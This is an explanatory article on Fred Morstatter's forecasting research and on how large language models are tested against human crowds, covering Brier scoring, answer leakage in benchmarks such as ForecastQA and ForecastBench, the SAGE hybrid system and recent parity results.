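# Fred Morstatter's evaluations of large language models as forecasters

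## Fred Morstatter's forecasting work and how a forecast is scored

Fred Morstatter is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) who has worked since 2017 on forecasting real-world events, such as elections, armed conflicts and price changes. He and his co-authors have tested both people and machines as forecasters, including statistical models, which extend a series of past figures into the future, and language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text. The largest language models, called large language models (LLMs), can now produce a probability for almost any question about the future, and researchers want to know how reliable these probabilities are.

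Fred Morstatter is a research associate professor of computer science at USC and a research team lead at its Information Sciences Institute, according to his staff page there. Forecasting is a small part of his work at the institute. Most of his papers deal with social media, misinformation and bias in AI systems, and an institute profile, *Cultural Intelligence for AI*, presents his forecasting as one branch of a wider study of human culture.

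Morstatter came to forecasting through the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Researchers in the programme studied whether machines could improve on the forecasts of human crowds. Morstatter served as "key personnel", a title that does not imply he led the work. In *It's Not Magic, It's Science*, Mesch (2020) credits the institute's forecasting system to Aram Galstyan, then director of its AI division, and a team of researchers. The paper with the main results has 29 authors.

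### The forecasting papers

The following works on forecasting come from Morstatter's publication list at the USC Information Sciences Institute and from later bibliographies. ForecastQA (2021) and the 2023 knowledge-graph study test language models. The rest concern other machine models, human forecasters, or both.

- 2019: *SAGE* introduced the team's entry in the IARPA competition, a system that combines human forecasts with those of statistical models.
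- 2019: Mirtaheri and colleagues proposed a method for forecasting geopolitical events from tensors, which are tables of numbers with more than two dimensions.
- 2020: Abeliuk, Benjamin, Morstatter and Galstyan measured how far machine forecasts influence human forecasters.
- 2020: Huang and colleagues built a neural network that decides how much weight each forecast in a crowd should carry.
- 2020: Matsui and colleagues used records of mouse clicks to pick out low-quality workers on forecasting platforms.
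- 2020: Mirtaheri and colleagues studied learning from a single example in temporal knowledge graphs, dated records of events that store who did what to whom and when.
- 2021: Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *FORECASTQA*, a paper that reached its conference a year after its first posting, tested language models on 10,392 questions about news events.
- 2021: Sethi and colleagues, in *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections*, set election forecasts from a model beside those of a prediction market, an exchange for contracts that pay out if an event happens.
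- 2022: Sethi, Seager and colleagues, in *Models, Markets, and Prediction Performance*, judged an election model by the profit it would make in trading against such a market.
- 2023: Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, reported how SAGE performed in the competition.
- 2023: Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*, tested LLMs on filling in the next event in a temporal knowledge graph.
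- 2024: Gurney, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines*, proposed crowd forecasting with machine help for armies and companies, without testing a forecaster.
- 2024: *Evaluating Prediction Mechanisms* set out the trading test as a general method.
- 2025: Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared three statistical models with a prediction market on the US elections of November 2024.

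None of these works compares a current LLM with a human crowd on the same questions. The bibliography *Fred Morstatter*, which lists at least 132 of his papers up to November 2025, contains no such study. There is no known later one, and he has made no known public statement on how the two compare. His recent LLM papers cover other topics, such as jailbreaks and removing learned material from a model. ForecastQA is the closest because it has a human baseline, but the humans were seven graduate students and the main model was BERT, which is small by present standards. The institute also lists a project for the US Office of Naval Research focused on "leveraging LLMs to train and scale forecasters", but the listing gives no results. Other researchers have compared LLMs with crowds, for example in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026).

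### From question to resolution

A forecasting question asks about a future event and has a deadline and a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding the answer. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce one from the IARPA competition, about the price of gasoline on the Nairobi market in November 2019.

The question opened on 4 September 2019. Forecasters saw its wording, the rule for settling it, a set of sliders that forced their probabilities to add up to 100%, and a box for justifying their numbers. Every question in the competition had between two and five possible answers, which did not overlap and together covered every outcome. For a question about a price, such answers are ranges. Forecasters could revise as often as they liked, and their last forecast stood until they did.

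Forecasting ended on 29 November, but the question could not be settled that day because the month's price had not been published. The rule specified the source, a public database run by the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, and the exact fields to read in it. Starting the following Wednesday, the organisers were to check once a week until they could retrieve the price. The question resolves when they retrieve it. The range containing the published price then counts as 1, every other range counts as 0, and scoring can begin. The rule is this exact because some official bodies, including the OECD, revise their past figures, so two people who look up the same figure on different days may find different values.

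A human crowd is many people's forecasts on the same question, combined into one. Suppose five forecasters put the probability that a price will fall within a given range at 40%, 60%, 70%, 75% and 90%. The median is 70% and the plain average is 67%. A more elaborate method would give extra weight to people with good records. Combining forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel. Gurney and colleagues trace the idea to Aristotle and to Francis Galton, who found that the pooled guesses of a crowd came close to the dressed weight of a cow. They also point out that people who know what the others think may move towards those views, and then the errors no longer cancel.

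A language model may have already seen the answer to a forecasting question, a problem the five forecasters of 2019 did not have. Each model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing. If a researcher in 2022 puts the Nairobi question to a model with a cutoff at the end of 2020, a correct answer might be a memory, because the price had been public for about a year at the cutoff and may be in the training data. A model with an earlier cutoff has the same problem if its search tool returns an article from December 2019. Any route by which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster is called leakage. Both academics and practitioners worry about it. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting programs and heard this concern.

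The sure way to prevent leakage is to ask only about events that have not happened yet. But the tester then has to wait for the outcomes, and questions in the IARPA competition stayed open for 87 days on average. Past questions can be scored at once but risk leakage. Dhawka and colleagues note that builders need both kinds, past questions to check a change quickly and open ones for a fair test.

The cutoff also affects which human forecasts can be fairly compared with a model's. A market price reflects news until the question resolves, while a model without a search tool has no information newer than its training data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* therefore uses two market baselines. One is the closing price, which serves as an upper bound on the crowd's performance. The other is the last price on or before each model's cutoff date, if one exists.

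### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950, is the usual measure of a probability forecast once the question has resolved. It is a squared error, so lower scores are better, and two versions are in use.

The simpler one applies to yes-no questions and looks only at the probability of "yes". If p is that probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (p − y)². It runs from 0 to 1. The other version adds up the squared errors over all the possible answers:

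Brier score = (p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (p_C − y_C)²

C is the number of possible answers, and y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. This version runs from 0 to 2 and also works for questions with three or more answers. Jin et al. and Benjamin et al. both use the 0-to-2 scale. In either version, the score for a set of questions is the average of the scores for the individual questions.

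A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale. The 0-to-2 scale adds the error for the 30% left on "no", (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for a total of 0.18. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second, whether or not the event happens. For yes-no questions, the score on the second scale is always twice the score on the first.

| Forecast | Event happens, 0-to-1 scale | Event happens, 0-to-2 scale | Event does not happen, 0-to-1 scale | Event does not happen, 0-to-2 scale |
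|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Raising a forecast from 70% to 90% improves the score by 0.08 on the first scale if the event happens and worsens it by 0.32 if it does not.

The Brier score also encourages forecasters to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, she should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² on the 0-to-1 scale, which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest, and therefore best, only when p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and Benjamin and colleagues give the property as one of their reasons for using the Brier score.

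The second term, q(1 − q), depends on the event's true probability and not on her forecast, so scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. A forecaster who always reports the true probability will average 0.21 on events with a true probability of 70%, but less than 0.05 on events with a true probability of 95%, even though her skill is the same. To correct for this, the SAGE team rescaled the scores for each question so that every question had the same average and spread before comparing groups of forecasters.

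The score also depends on the number of possible answers. On the 0-to-2 scale, someone who knows nothing and spreads the probability evenly over C answers scores (C − 1)/C, which is 0.5 for two answers and 0.75 for four. ForecastQA's test set has 584 yes-no questions and 508 with four choices, so an even spread on every question would score about 0.62. That is a tougher baseline for the models than the paper's "random" one, which scores 0.75.

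Confusing the scales can reverse the judgment of a forecaster. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* lists a Brier score of 0.273 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an LLM from Anthropic, on a set of 208 questions. For yes-no questions, that score is slightly worse than answering 50% every time on the 0-to-1 scale, but it would be far better than 50% every time on the 0-to-2 scale.

Forecasting scores on the same scale are not always directly comparable. On the 0-to-2 scale, the best official SAGE forecast scored about 0.31 and the best language model in ForecastQA about 0.54, but this doesn't show that SAGE was the better forecaster, because the questions were different. SAGE's score also used a variant of the formula for questions whose answers have a natural order, such as price ranges, where the plain formula would score a near miss as badly as a wild guess. Finally, the SAGE figure is an average over every day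 that a question was open, including the last days, when much of the news was already known, whereas each ForecastQA model answered a question once.

Averaging daily scores rewards being right early, which is often what a user of forecasts wants. On a 60-day yes-no question about an event that does happen, a forecaster who stays at 70% throughout scores 0.18 on the 0-to-2 scale. Another who stays at 50% for the first 30 days and then moves to 90% averages a worse 0.26, despite ending up closer to the truth. Sethi and colleagues object that daily averaging can also reward a defect. A badly built model's forecasts may swing in ways that an observer could have predicted, and if the swings happen to point towards the eventual outcome, the daily average improves.

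## How the tests keep a language model from knowing the answer

Morstatter and his co-authors tested language models in two papers, which address different ways the answers could leak to the model. ForecastQA limits the text available to the model during the test, and the 2023 knowledge-graph study includes a check for answers the model might have learned in training.

### ForecastQA

Jin and colleagues began with 509,776 English-language articles that 21 news outlets had published between 2015 and 2019. They hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them random articles from 2019. The workers had to write questions that people could have guessed at, but not answered with certainty, on any day before the article was published. Each question needed a time phrase, such as "in September 2019". The workers also marked the correct answer and the sentence that supported it,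 and for multiple-choice questions they made up three wrong answers. One question was "Who will drop Japan as a trading partner in August 2019?" The correct answer was South Korea, and the wrong answers were South Africa, Syria and Portugal.

The team then gave each question a date. According to the paper's main text, this was the first day of the month the article appeared. But the dataset has 218 different dates and 2019 had only 12 months, so the team must have set many of them another way. According to the appendix, three more workers could propose a date for each question, and the team used the earliest. The same workers voted on whether an educated guess was possible and whether anyone could already have been sure of the answer. These checks removed 31% of the questions.

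The model could read only articles published before the question's date. The article behind the question always came out on or after that date, so the model could not read it. For each question, a keyword search picked ten of the permitted articles. For the Japan question, for example, the permitted articles included one from 1 January 2019 about the anger between Seoul and Tokyo, which doesn't contain the answer but makes South Korea the best guess.

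Some questions that passed the vote hardly involve forecasting, such as who would host the 2020 Olympics, which had been settled years before, and how old Roger Federer would be in August 2019. The scores therefore partly measure general knowledge.

The main model was BERT, which Google released in October 2018. Jin and colleagues trained it further on 8,210 of the questions, with their answers, and tested it on 1,092 others. They gave some versions only the question and the possible answers, and gave others the ten articles as well.

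| Forecaster | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 37.8% |
| BERT without articles (larger version) | 57.6% |
| BERT with articles (best version) | 60.1% |
| People with the same ten articles | 71.2% |
| People with Google Search | 79.4% |

These scores are old, and we can infer little from them about today's much larger models. The articles added only 2.5 percentage points to BERT's accuracy, and the version without articles had the better Brier score (0.543 against 0.589). Poor reading comprehension was part of the problem, since a smaller BERT answered only 76.9% of questions correctly even when the team gave it the article that contained the answer.

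The human comparison is weaker than the table suggests. The paper's headline gap of 19 points is between a model given ten articles and people who could search the web. When both had the same articles, the gap was 11 points. The seven graduate students answered a sample of 150 questions, and the team used their majority answer. They were working after the events, so the team asked them to ignore what they knew and to skip a question if they couldn't. On average, they skipped 28.3% of the questions. The models had to answer every question, including those about well-known events, which the students were most likely to skip.

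The students who searched Google were also supposed to use only articles from before the question's date, but Google's date filter is unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on 393 resolved forecasting questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the date limit, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Leakage may therefore explain some of Google Search's 8-point advantage over the ten articles.

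### What the date limit does not cover

Limiting the articles does not affect what the model learned in training, which is why Jin and colleagues chose BERT over newer models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat a model's release date as the only safe upper limit on its knowledge, since the developer cannot have trained it on text that did not exist yet. BERT meets this standard because it was released before the earliest question date, 1 January 2019.

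RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, came out in July 2019, in the middle of the period that the questions cover, so its training data could include some of the answers. Jin and colleagues reported its results only in an appendix, where its larger version scored 61.3% against 59.1% for BERT in the same set-up. The extra two points could come from leaked news or from a better model. A separate score for the questions dated August to November would have helped to tell which, since RoBERTa's training data cannot include those answers.

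The protection thus came from the age of the model, and it no longer works because current LLMs have all trained on text from long after 2019. A high score on ForecastQA today could come largely from memory.

There may be a second gap in the further training. The paper gives the number of questions used for training and for testing, but does not mention sorting them by date. If the split was random, BERT learned the answers to some questions from late 2019 before facing test questions from the spring. Zou, Xiao and colleagues avoided this in their own dataset, Autocast. They explain in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) that a random split does not reproduce the conditions of forecasting. For example, a model that has learned who won an election can probably infer who won the primaries.

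### The knowledge-graph study

Lee and colleagues gave LLMs the narrower task of filling in the missing subject or object of an event in a temporal knowledge graph. The team collected up to 100 earlier events with the same subject, or with the same subject and relation (the type of event), and listed them in the prompt in chronological order, one per line. They labeled each possible answer with a number and ended the last line where the answer belonged.

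An LLM gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The team ranked the answers by the probabilities of their labels. It used labels instead of names because a name can consist of several pieces, which makes its probability hard to obtain. The models got no training for the task, so they could find patterns only in the prompt.

Here is an invented example in a simplified version of this format. In the right-hand column, numbers replace the names: 7 stands for the militia, 4 for "attacks", 10 for the town of Meluco and 36 for the town of Namatil.

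| With names | With numbers |
|---|---|
| 1: Militia, attacks, 0. Meluco | 1: 7, 4, 0. 10 |
| 2: Militia, attacks, 1. Namatil | 2: 7, 4, 1. 36 |
| 3: Militia, attacks, 0. Meluco | 3: 7, 4, 0. 10 |
| 4: Militia, attacks, 1. Namatil | 4: 7, 4, 1. 36 |
| 5: Militia, attacks, | 5: 7, 4, |

Suppose the model gives label 0 a probability of 55% and label 1 a probability of 30%. Meluco then ranks first, and the prediction counts as a hit if the militia attacks Meluco on day 5. A rule that repeats the latest answer would choose Namatil, and a rule that picks the most frequent answer would find a tie. Only a forecaster that detects the alternation has a reason to choose Meluco. The right-hand column shows the same alternation but contains nothing that a model could link to a news report about Mozambique.

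Lee and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX, an open 20-billion-parameter LLM, with five models that other researchers had built and trained for this task. The table shows how often each model's top-ranked answer was correct. The GPT-NeoX result is from the better of two ways of choosing past events.

| Dataset | GPT-NeoX | Purpose-built models, median | Purpose-built models, best | Latest answer | Most frequent answer |
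|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO (general facts, by year) | 78.7% | 78.7% | 84.5% | 88.6% | 76.6% |
| WIKI (general facts, by year) | 72.1% | 74.7% | 78.6% | 70.1% | 54.9% |
| ICEWS14 (political events, by day) | 32.4% | 31.9% | 33.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| ICEWS18 (political events, by day) | 19.6% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| Conflict in Cabo Delgado, Mozambique, by day | 32.4% | 32.0% | 44.6% | – | – |

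GPT-NeoX was about as good as a typical purpose-built model but never as good as the best. On YAGO, repeating the latest answer beat every model, which Lee and colleagues attribute to such datasets turning long-lasting facts into yearly entries. The political events are a better test, and GPT-NeoX clearly beat both simple rules on them. All these predictions were for only one step ahead, because the prompt included the true events up to that point. When the model had to use its own earlier predictions instead, its score on ICEWS14 fell to 24.7%.

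The team compared names and numbers using a smaller LLM, GPT-J. The choice changed the score by only about 0.4 percentage points on average. On ICEWS14, GPT-J got 29.3% with numbers and 28.5% with names. The difference was larger on the Mozambique data, where it got 36.4% with numbers and 29.3% with names, but that test set has only 222 events.

The result matters because the dates of the test events do little to rule out recall. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were both trained on the Pile, a text collection published at the end of 2020, after the events in ICEWS14 and ICEWS18. Only the Mozambique test, which runs from October 2021 to March 2022, covers events later than the collection. When numbers replace the names, the models' score cannot come from recalling named people, groups and places. The models could still have recalled events when they saw the names, with recall helping in some cases and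 misleading in others.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the study that its developer had tuned to follow instructions, behaved differently from the others. It scored 18.6% on ICEWS14 with names and 16.2% with numbers. The difference could come from memory or from a useful understanding of who the actors are, and the test cannot separate the two. The model also did worse than the rule that picks the most frequent answer.

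The number test also reveals little about how well a model would answer most forecasting questions. Forecasting the price of gasoline in Nairobi requires knowledge of oil markets, taxes and exchange rates, and replacing the words with numbers would keep a model from using that knowledge. The method can only rank answers that already appear in the listed history, so it can never predict a new one. The study also did not check whether the probabilities behind the ranking were accurate.

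### Leakage through the questions

Paleka and colleagues found that the choice of questions can reveal answers. Their example is a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a tester in 2025 includes it among the resolved questions, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, had this flaw. Testers can avoid it by using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

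Questions written from news articles after the event have a related weakness, since news mostly covers things that happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one recent dataset of this kind and gave it no articles. Its accuracy reached up to 80% on four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. On yes-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same method reached only 55% and 59% (guessing gives 50%).

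ForecastQA's questions also came from news articles published after the event. BERT got 45.4% of the four-choice questions right without being given any articles, and some of that may reflect clues in the wording. Adding copies of questions altered to have the opposite answer helps somewhat, but many questions are still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

### Leakage through search

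Web pages change after publication, and their sidebars and comments show newer material. A search engine's ranking can also reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. Such leaks can make a forecaster look much more accurate than it is. In an experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, the Brier score improved from 0.24 with pages without leaks to 0.10 with pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it.

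ForecastQA gave its models a fixed archive with a simple keyword search, which avoids most of this. In this respect the older design is safer than many newer ones, but a forecaster can find only what the archive contains.

In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tried to keep live web search from revealing the answer. They accepted a question only if the model's training cutoff came before the forecast date, and they limited the search to material from before the day of resolution. A second language model then deleted any result that mentioned something later. This model was not given the question or the answer, so it could not favour results that pointed to the correct answer.

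To check the filter, the team had an LLM examine 10,000 search results that had passed it. The LLM found facts from after the date limit in 137 of them, or 1.37%. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results the LLM had cleared. But that rate is per search result, and about seven results per prediction passed the filter in the trials of four models for which Ma and colleagues give counts. If leaks were spread at random, about 9% of predictions would have at least one leak among their search results.

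The same four models also answered the questions with the date limit but without the filter, and scored 13 to 16 points higher out of 100. Leakage probably explains much of the rise, but may not explain all of it, because the filter removed more than half of the search results, including harmless ones such as schedules of upcoming events.

Even a filter that works perfectly can let the answer through if the recorded resolution date is too late. For a question about the top three in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, the recorded date was 8 June, so the model could read anything published up to 7 June, and a report with the result appeared that day. One version of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and was right in all three attempts, while another version, which did not search, was wrong in all three.

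### Leakage through training

A language model may have information from after its stated training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met President Xi that year, and it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this could have been a lucky guess, since newspapers had discussed a November visit in October. Developers may also add newer information in later stages of training or in the instructions that accompany every conversation. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date instead.

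*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler method, telling the model to ignore what it knows, on nine LLMs and 477 questions from Metaculus. The answers to 201 questions were known before every model's cutoff, and the answers to the other 276 came after all the cutoffs. The models were told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, they should have done about equally well on both sets.

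The instruction removed only 48% of the advantage on the older questions. It worked worst on politics and geopolitics, the subject of most of Morstatter's forecasting work, where it removed a third. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited the parliaments that had ratified the accession.

Two checks make it unlikely that the older questions were easier. Human forecasters on Metaculus had nearly the same Brier score on both sets, 0.232 and 0.243. And on questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known.

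Reading the model's explanations does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues found almost no forbidden facts in them, even where the scores showed that the models were using memorized information. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) proposes a system that splits a model's explanation into single claims, checks when each became public, and makes a new forecast from the permitted claims alone. It works well against leaks from search. On questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, it cut the share of leaked material in their reasoning, weighted by influence on the forecast, from 17–19% to 3–4%. But the system can only check what the model writes down, and memorized information can change a forecast without appearing there.

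### Questions that nobody can answer yet

ForecastBench, a benchmark by Ezra Karger and colleagues, avoids leaked outcomes by asking only about events that have not been decided, and scores the forecasts as the answers come in. The same questions can't be reused to test a model with a later training cutoff, because it may have seen the answers in training.

An unresolved question can still be a poor measure of forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that half of the 6,402 questions they counted in ForecastBench came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates about whether the number of events in a country would rise. Questions from one period also depend on the same large events. A model that treats one outcome of a presidential election as certain has a good chance of coming first and an equal chance of doing badly, so a high rank in a single period may be luck.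 Tests that start from several dates reduce this risk.

Human forecasts can also leak. Many open questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites that publish the crowd's current probability. A model with web access can copy that probability and appear to forecast as well as the crowd without having forecast anything. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving every model the market price and measuring only how much the model improves on it.

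## How machine forecasts compare and combine with human crowds

Copying spoils a comparison between a machine and a crowd, but sharing information between them makes sense when the aim is a better forecast. Morstatter and his colleagues built SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events) for this purpose. Many of its users could see a machine's forecast before making their own, and the system then combined human and machine forecasts into one.

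The machine forecasters in SAGE were mostly statistical models, and none were LLMs. SAGE used one language model, BERT, but only to compare the wording of questions so that the site could recommend suitable ones to each user.

### How SAGE made a forecast

In *SAGE*, Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues (2019) described a question shown to users about the closing price of Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on 11 January 2019. The three possible answers were less than 20,550, between 20,550 and 21,750, and more than 21,750. Users saw a chart of past prices followed by the machine's prediction, and could switch between models or change the period of past data.

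The machine turns a predicted price into a forecast by calculating the probability of each range. In an invented example, a model predicts a price of 20,900, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 600. The three ranges then have probabilities of 28%, 64% and 8%.

The software had to find the right data series from the question's wording, sometimes in a data source that had become known only hours earlier. At first it relied on ARIMA, a standard model that predicts the next value from recent values and recent errors. The best of the 28 models the team considered was nearly as simple. It averaged ARIMA with exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight, and it clearly beat a neural network. Benjamin and colleagues explain that too few questions had resolved in the early months to tune anything more complex.

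Only about 45% of the competition's questions had an obvious data series. For a question without one, such as whether Pakistan would attack or be attacked before 1 February 2019, SAGE looked up similar events in ICEWS, the event record behind two of the datasets in the knowledge-graph study. It showed users a heat map of how often such events had occurred, which gave them a base rate but no indication of whether the coming month would be different. The team also built forecasting models for these questions, but the models either covered very few questions or performed poorly.

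Morstatter had described this limit while the work was under way. In USC Viterbi's *ISI Spotlight* interview of 2 April 2019, he said that "the questions we answer best are quantitative in nature", because large datasets exist for them. Questions about events that had rarely or never happened were harder. His example was whether a country would release a certain prisoner by a given date: "there's no dataset you can look at for that." The team was trying to use other events in the country instead.

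To combine the human forecasts, SAGE kept only the most recent 40% on each question and gave more weight to the newer ones among them. It also gave more weight to people who had a good record, revised often in small steps, or wrote long justifications with sources. SAGE moved individual forecasts away from 0% and 100% because individuals tend to be overconfident. The average of a crowd tends to be too cautious, so it then moved the combined forecast back towards the extremes.

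The most accurate version then gave the machine the weight of eight average forecasters on questions with a data series and four on the others. If twenty average forecasters say 50% on a question with a data series and the machine's forecast is 80%, the result is about 59%, ignoring the other adjustments. With only two forecasters, it is 74%. The machine therefore affects the result most on questions that few people have answered.

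### What the competition found

The main trial of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition ran from April to November 2019, with 1,085 people and 398 questions. The SAGE team randomly divided its 547 users into three groups. The organisers ran a control group of 538 people, drawn from the same pool, on a different platform without charts or machine forecasts.

The table gives the groups' Brier scores, which the team rescaled so that 0 is average. Lower scores are better, and a quarter of each group's scores were better than the figure in the last column.

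| Group | What users saw | Mean | Best-quarter mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Question only | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Data | News and charts of past values | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| Models | The same, plus ARIMA's forecast | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Interactive | The same, plus tools to adjust the model | 0.002 | −0.508 |

On average, none of the SAGE groups did better than the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that machine forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones. The benefit was largest on the 177 questions with charts, where skilled users who saw the model's forecast scored −0.618, against −0.545 in the control group, a gain of 0.07 standard deviations. This may overstate the benefit, because scores in the models group were the most spread out, and a wider spread by itself tends to improve the best-quarter mark. The interactive tools had no clear benefit, and participants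 rarely used them.

SAGE's advantage was clearer in the combined forecasts. Its best official forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the best control forecast's 0.3398. Relative to the variation in scores, the effect was small (d = 0.126, below the 0.2 conventionally considered small).

Little of that gain came from adding machine forecasts to the crowd's. When the team reconstructed the gain step by step, SAGE's better method of weighting people accounted for about 31%. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own users to those of the control group brought the total to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts supplied the last 3%. The middle step is hard to interpret because it doubled the crowd, and about two-thirds of the added people were in groups that could see machine forecasts. The improvement at that step could come from people seeing those forecasts or from having more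 people.

A narrower comparison, limited to questions that the strongest model covered, suggests that the machine forecasts helped. Crowds that had seen machine forecasts scored 6% better than crowds that hadn't, and adding the machine's forecast to the combination gained another 2 to 3 points. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own. By comparison, a half-hour training course improved individual forecasters by d = 0.56.

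In February 2020, Morstatter gave Mesch a more positive summary. He said, "Forecasters are doing better than the control system which only has human forecasters," and credited the machine models. The results published three years later support his claim for the combined forecast and perhaps for the best users, but not for the average user.

The best argument for SAGE's machines was that they saved human effort. When the team deleted the forecasts of randomly chosen users, the combined forecast got worse, but less so when it included the machine's forecasts. The machines also did well and badly on different questions from the crowd. Across 153 questions, the best model's scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with those of the best human-only combination.

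### LLMs against human crowds

Other researchers have compared LLMs with crowds, and their results have changed quickly. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on Metaculus. It was less accurate than the median of the human crowd and not significantly better than answering 50% every time. A year later, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of twelve LLMs on 31 yes-no questions and could not distinguish its accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. With so few questions, however, they could have missed a sizeable difference. Lu (2025) tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best of them had better Brier scores than the crowd but did clearly worse than expert forecasters.

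ForecastBench uses a stronger human baseline, the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, who are selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the superforecasters were still ahead of every LLM. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several LLMs with a search for current news. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16%. These percentages are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they do not prove it.

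Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives October scores on the benchmark's index, where answering 50% every time earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The best specialised AI systems had caught up with superforecasters, scoring 68.8 against 68.9. LLMs without special tuning scored just over 61, still slightly behind ordinary people at 62.8.

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the same new questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The table shows the bot team's score on Metaculus's scale, where 0 is a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better. The last result comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

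| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

Individual professionals held on to a lead for longer. In spring 2026, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did.

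Results from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions open to people and bots, support the same conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that on 20 August, while that contest was still running, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches. With so few questions, luck strongly influences who comes first.

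### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems are answering new questions. The benchmark adjusts for question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as the two sets of questions grow further apart in time. The Forecasting Research Institute had listed this weakness in its post and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

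The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment itself cited them, since Metaculus' *FutureEval* had described the professionals' lead up to then as "a large margin". Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reported the spring result in September, and the summer result followed in December. Most of that margin disappeared over the two seasons. This is the best evidence that parity is real, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

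Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its own teams discuss questions and revise. The objection is fair, although the benchmark uses the group's median forecast, so the humans still benefit from pooling. Metaculus likewise calculates its team's forecast from ten separate ones. Neither test compares an LLM with a team that discussed the questions together.

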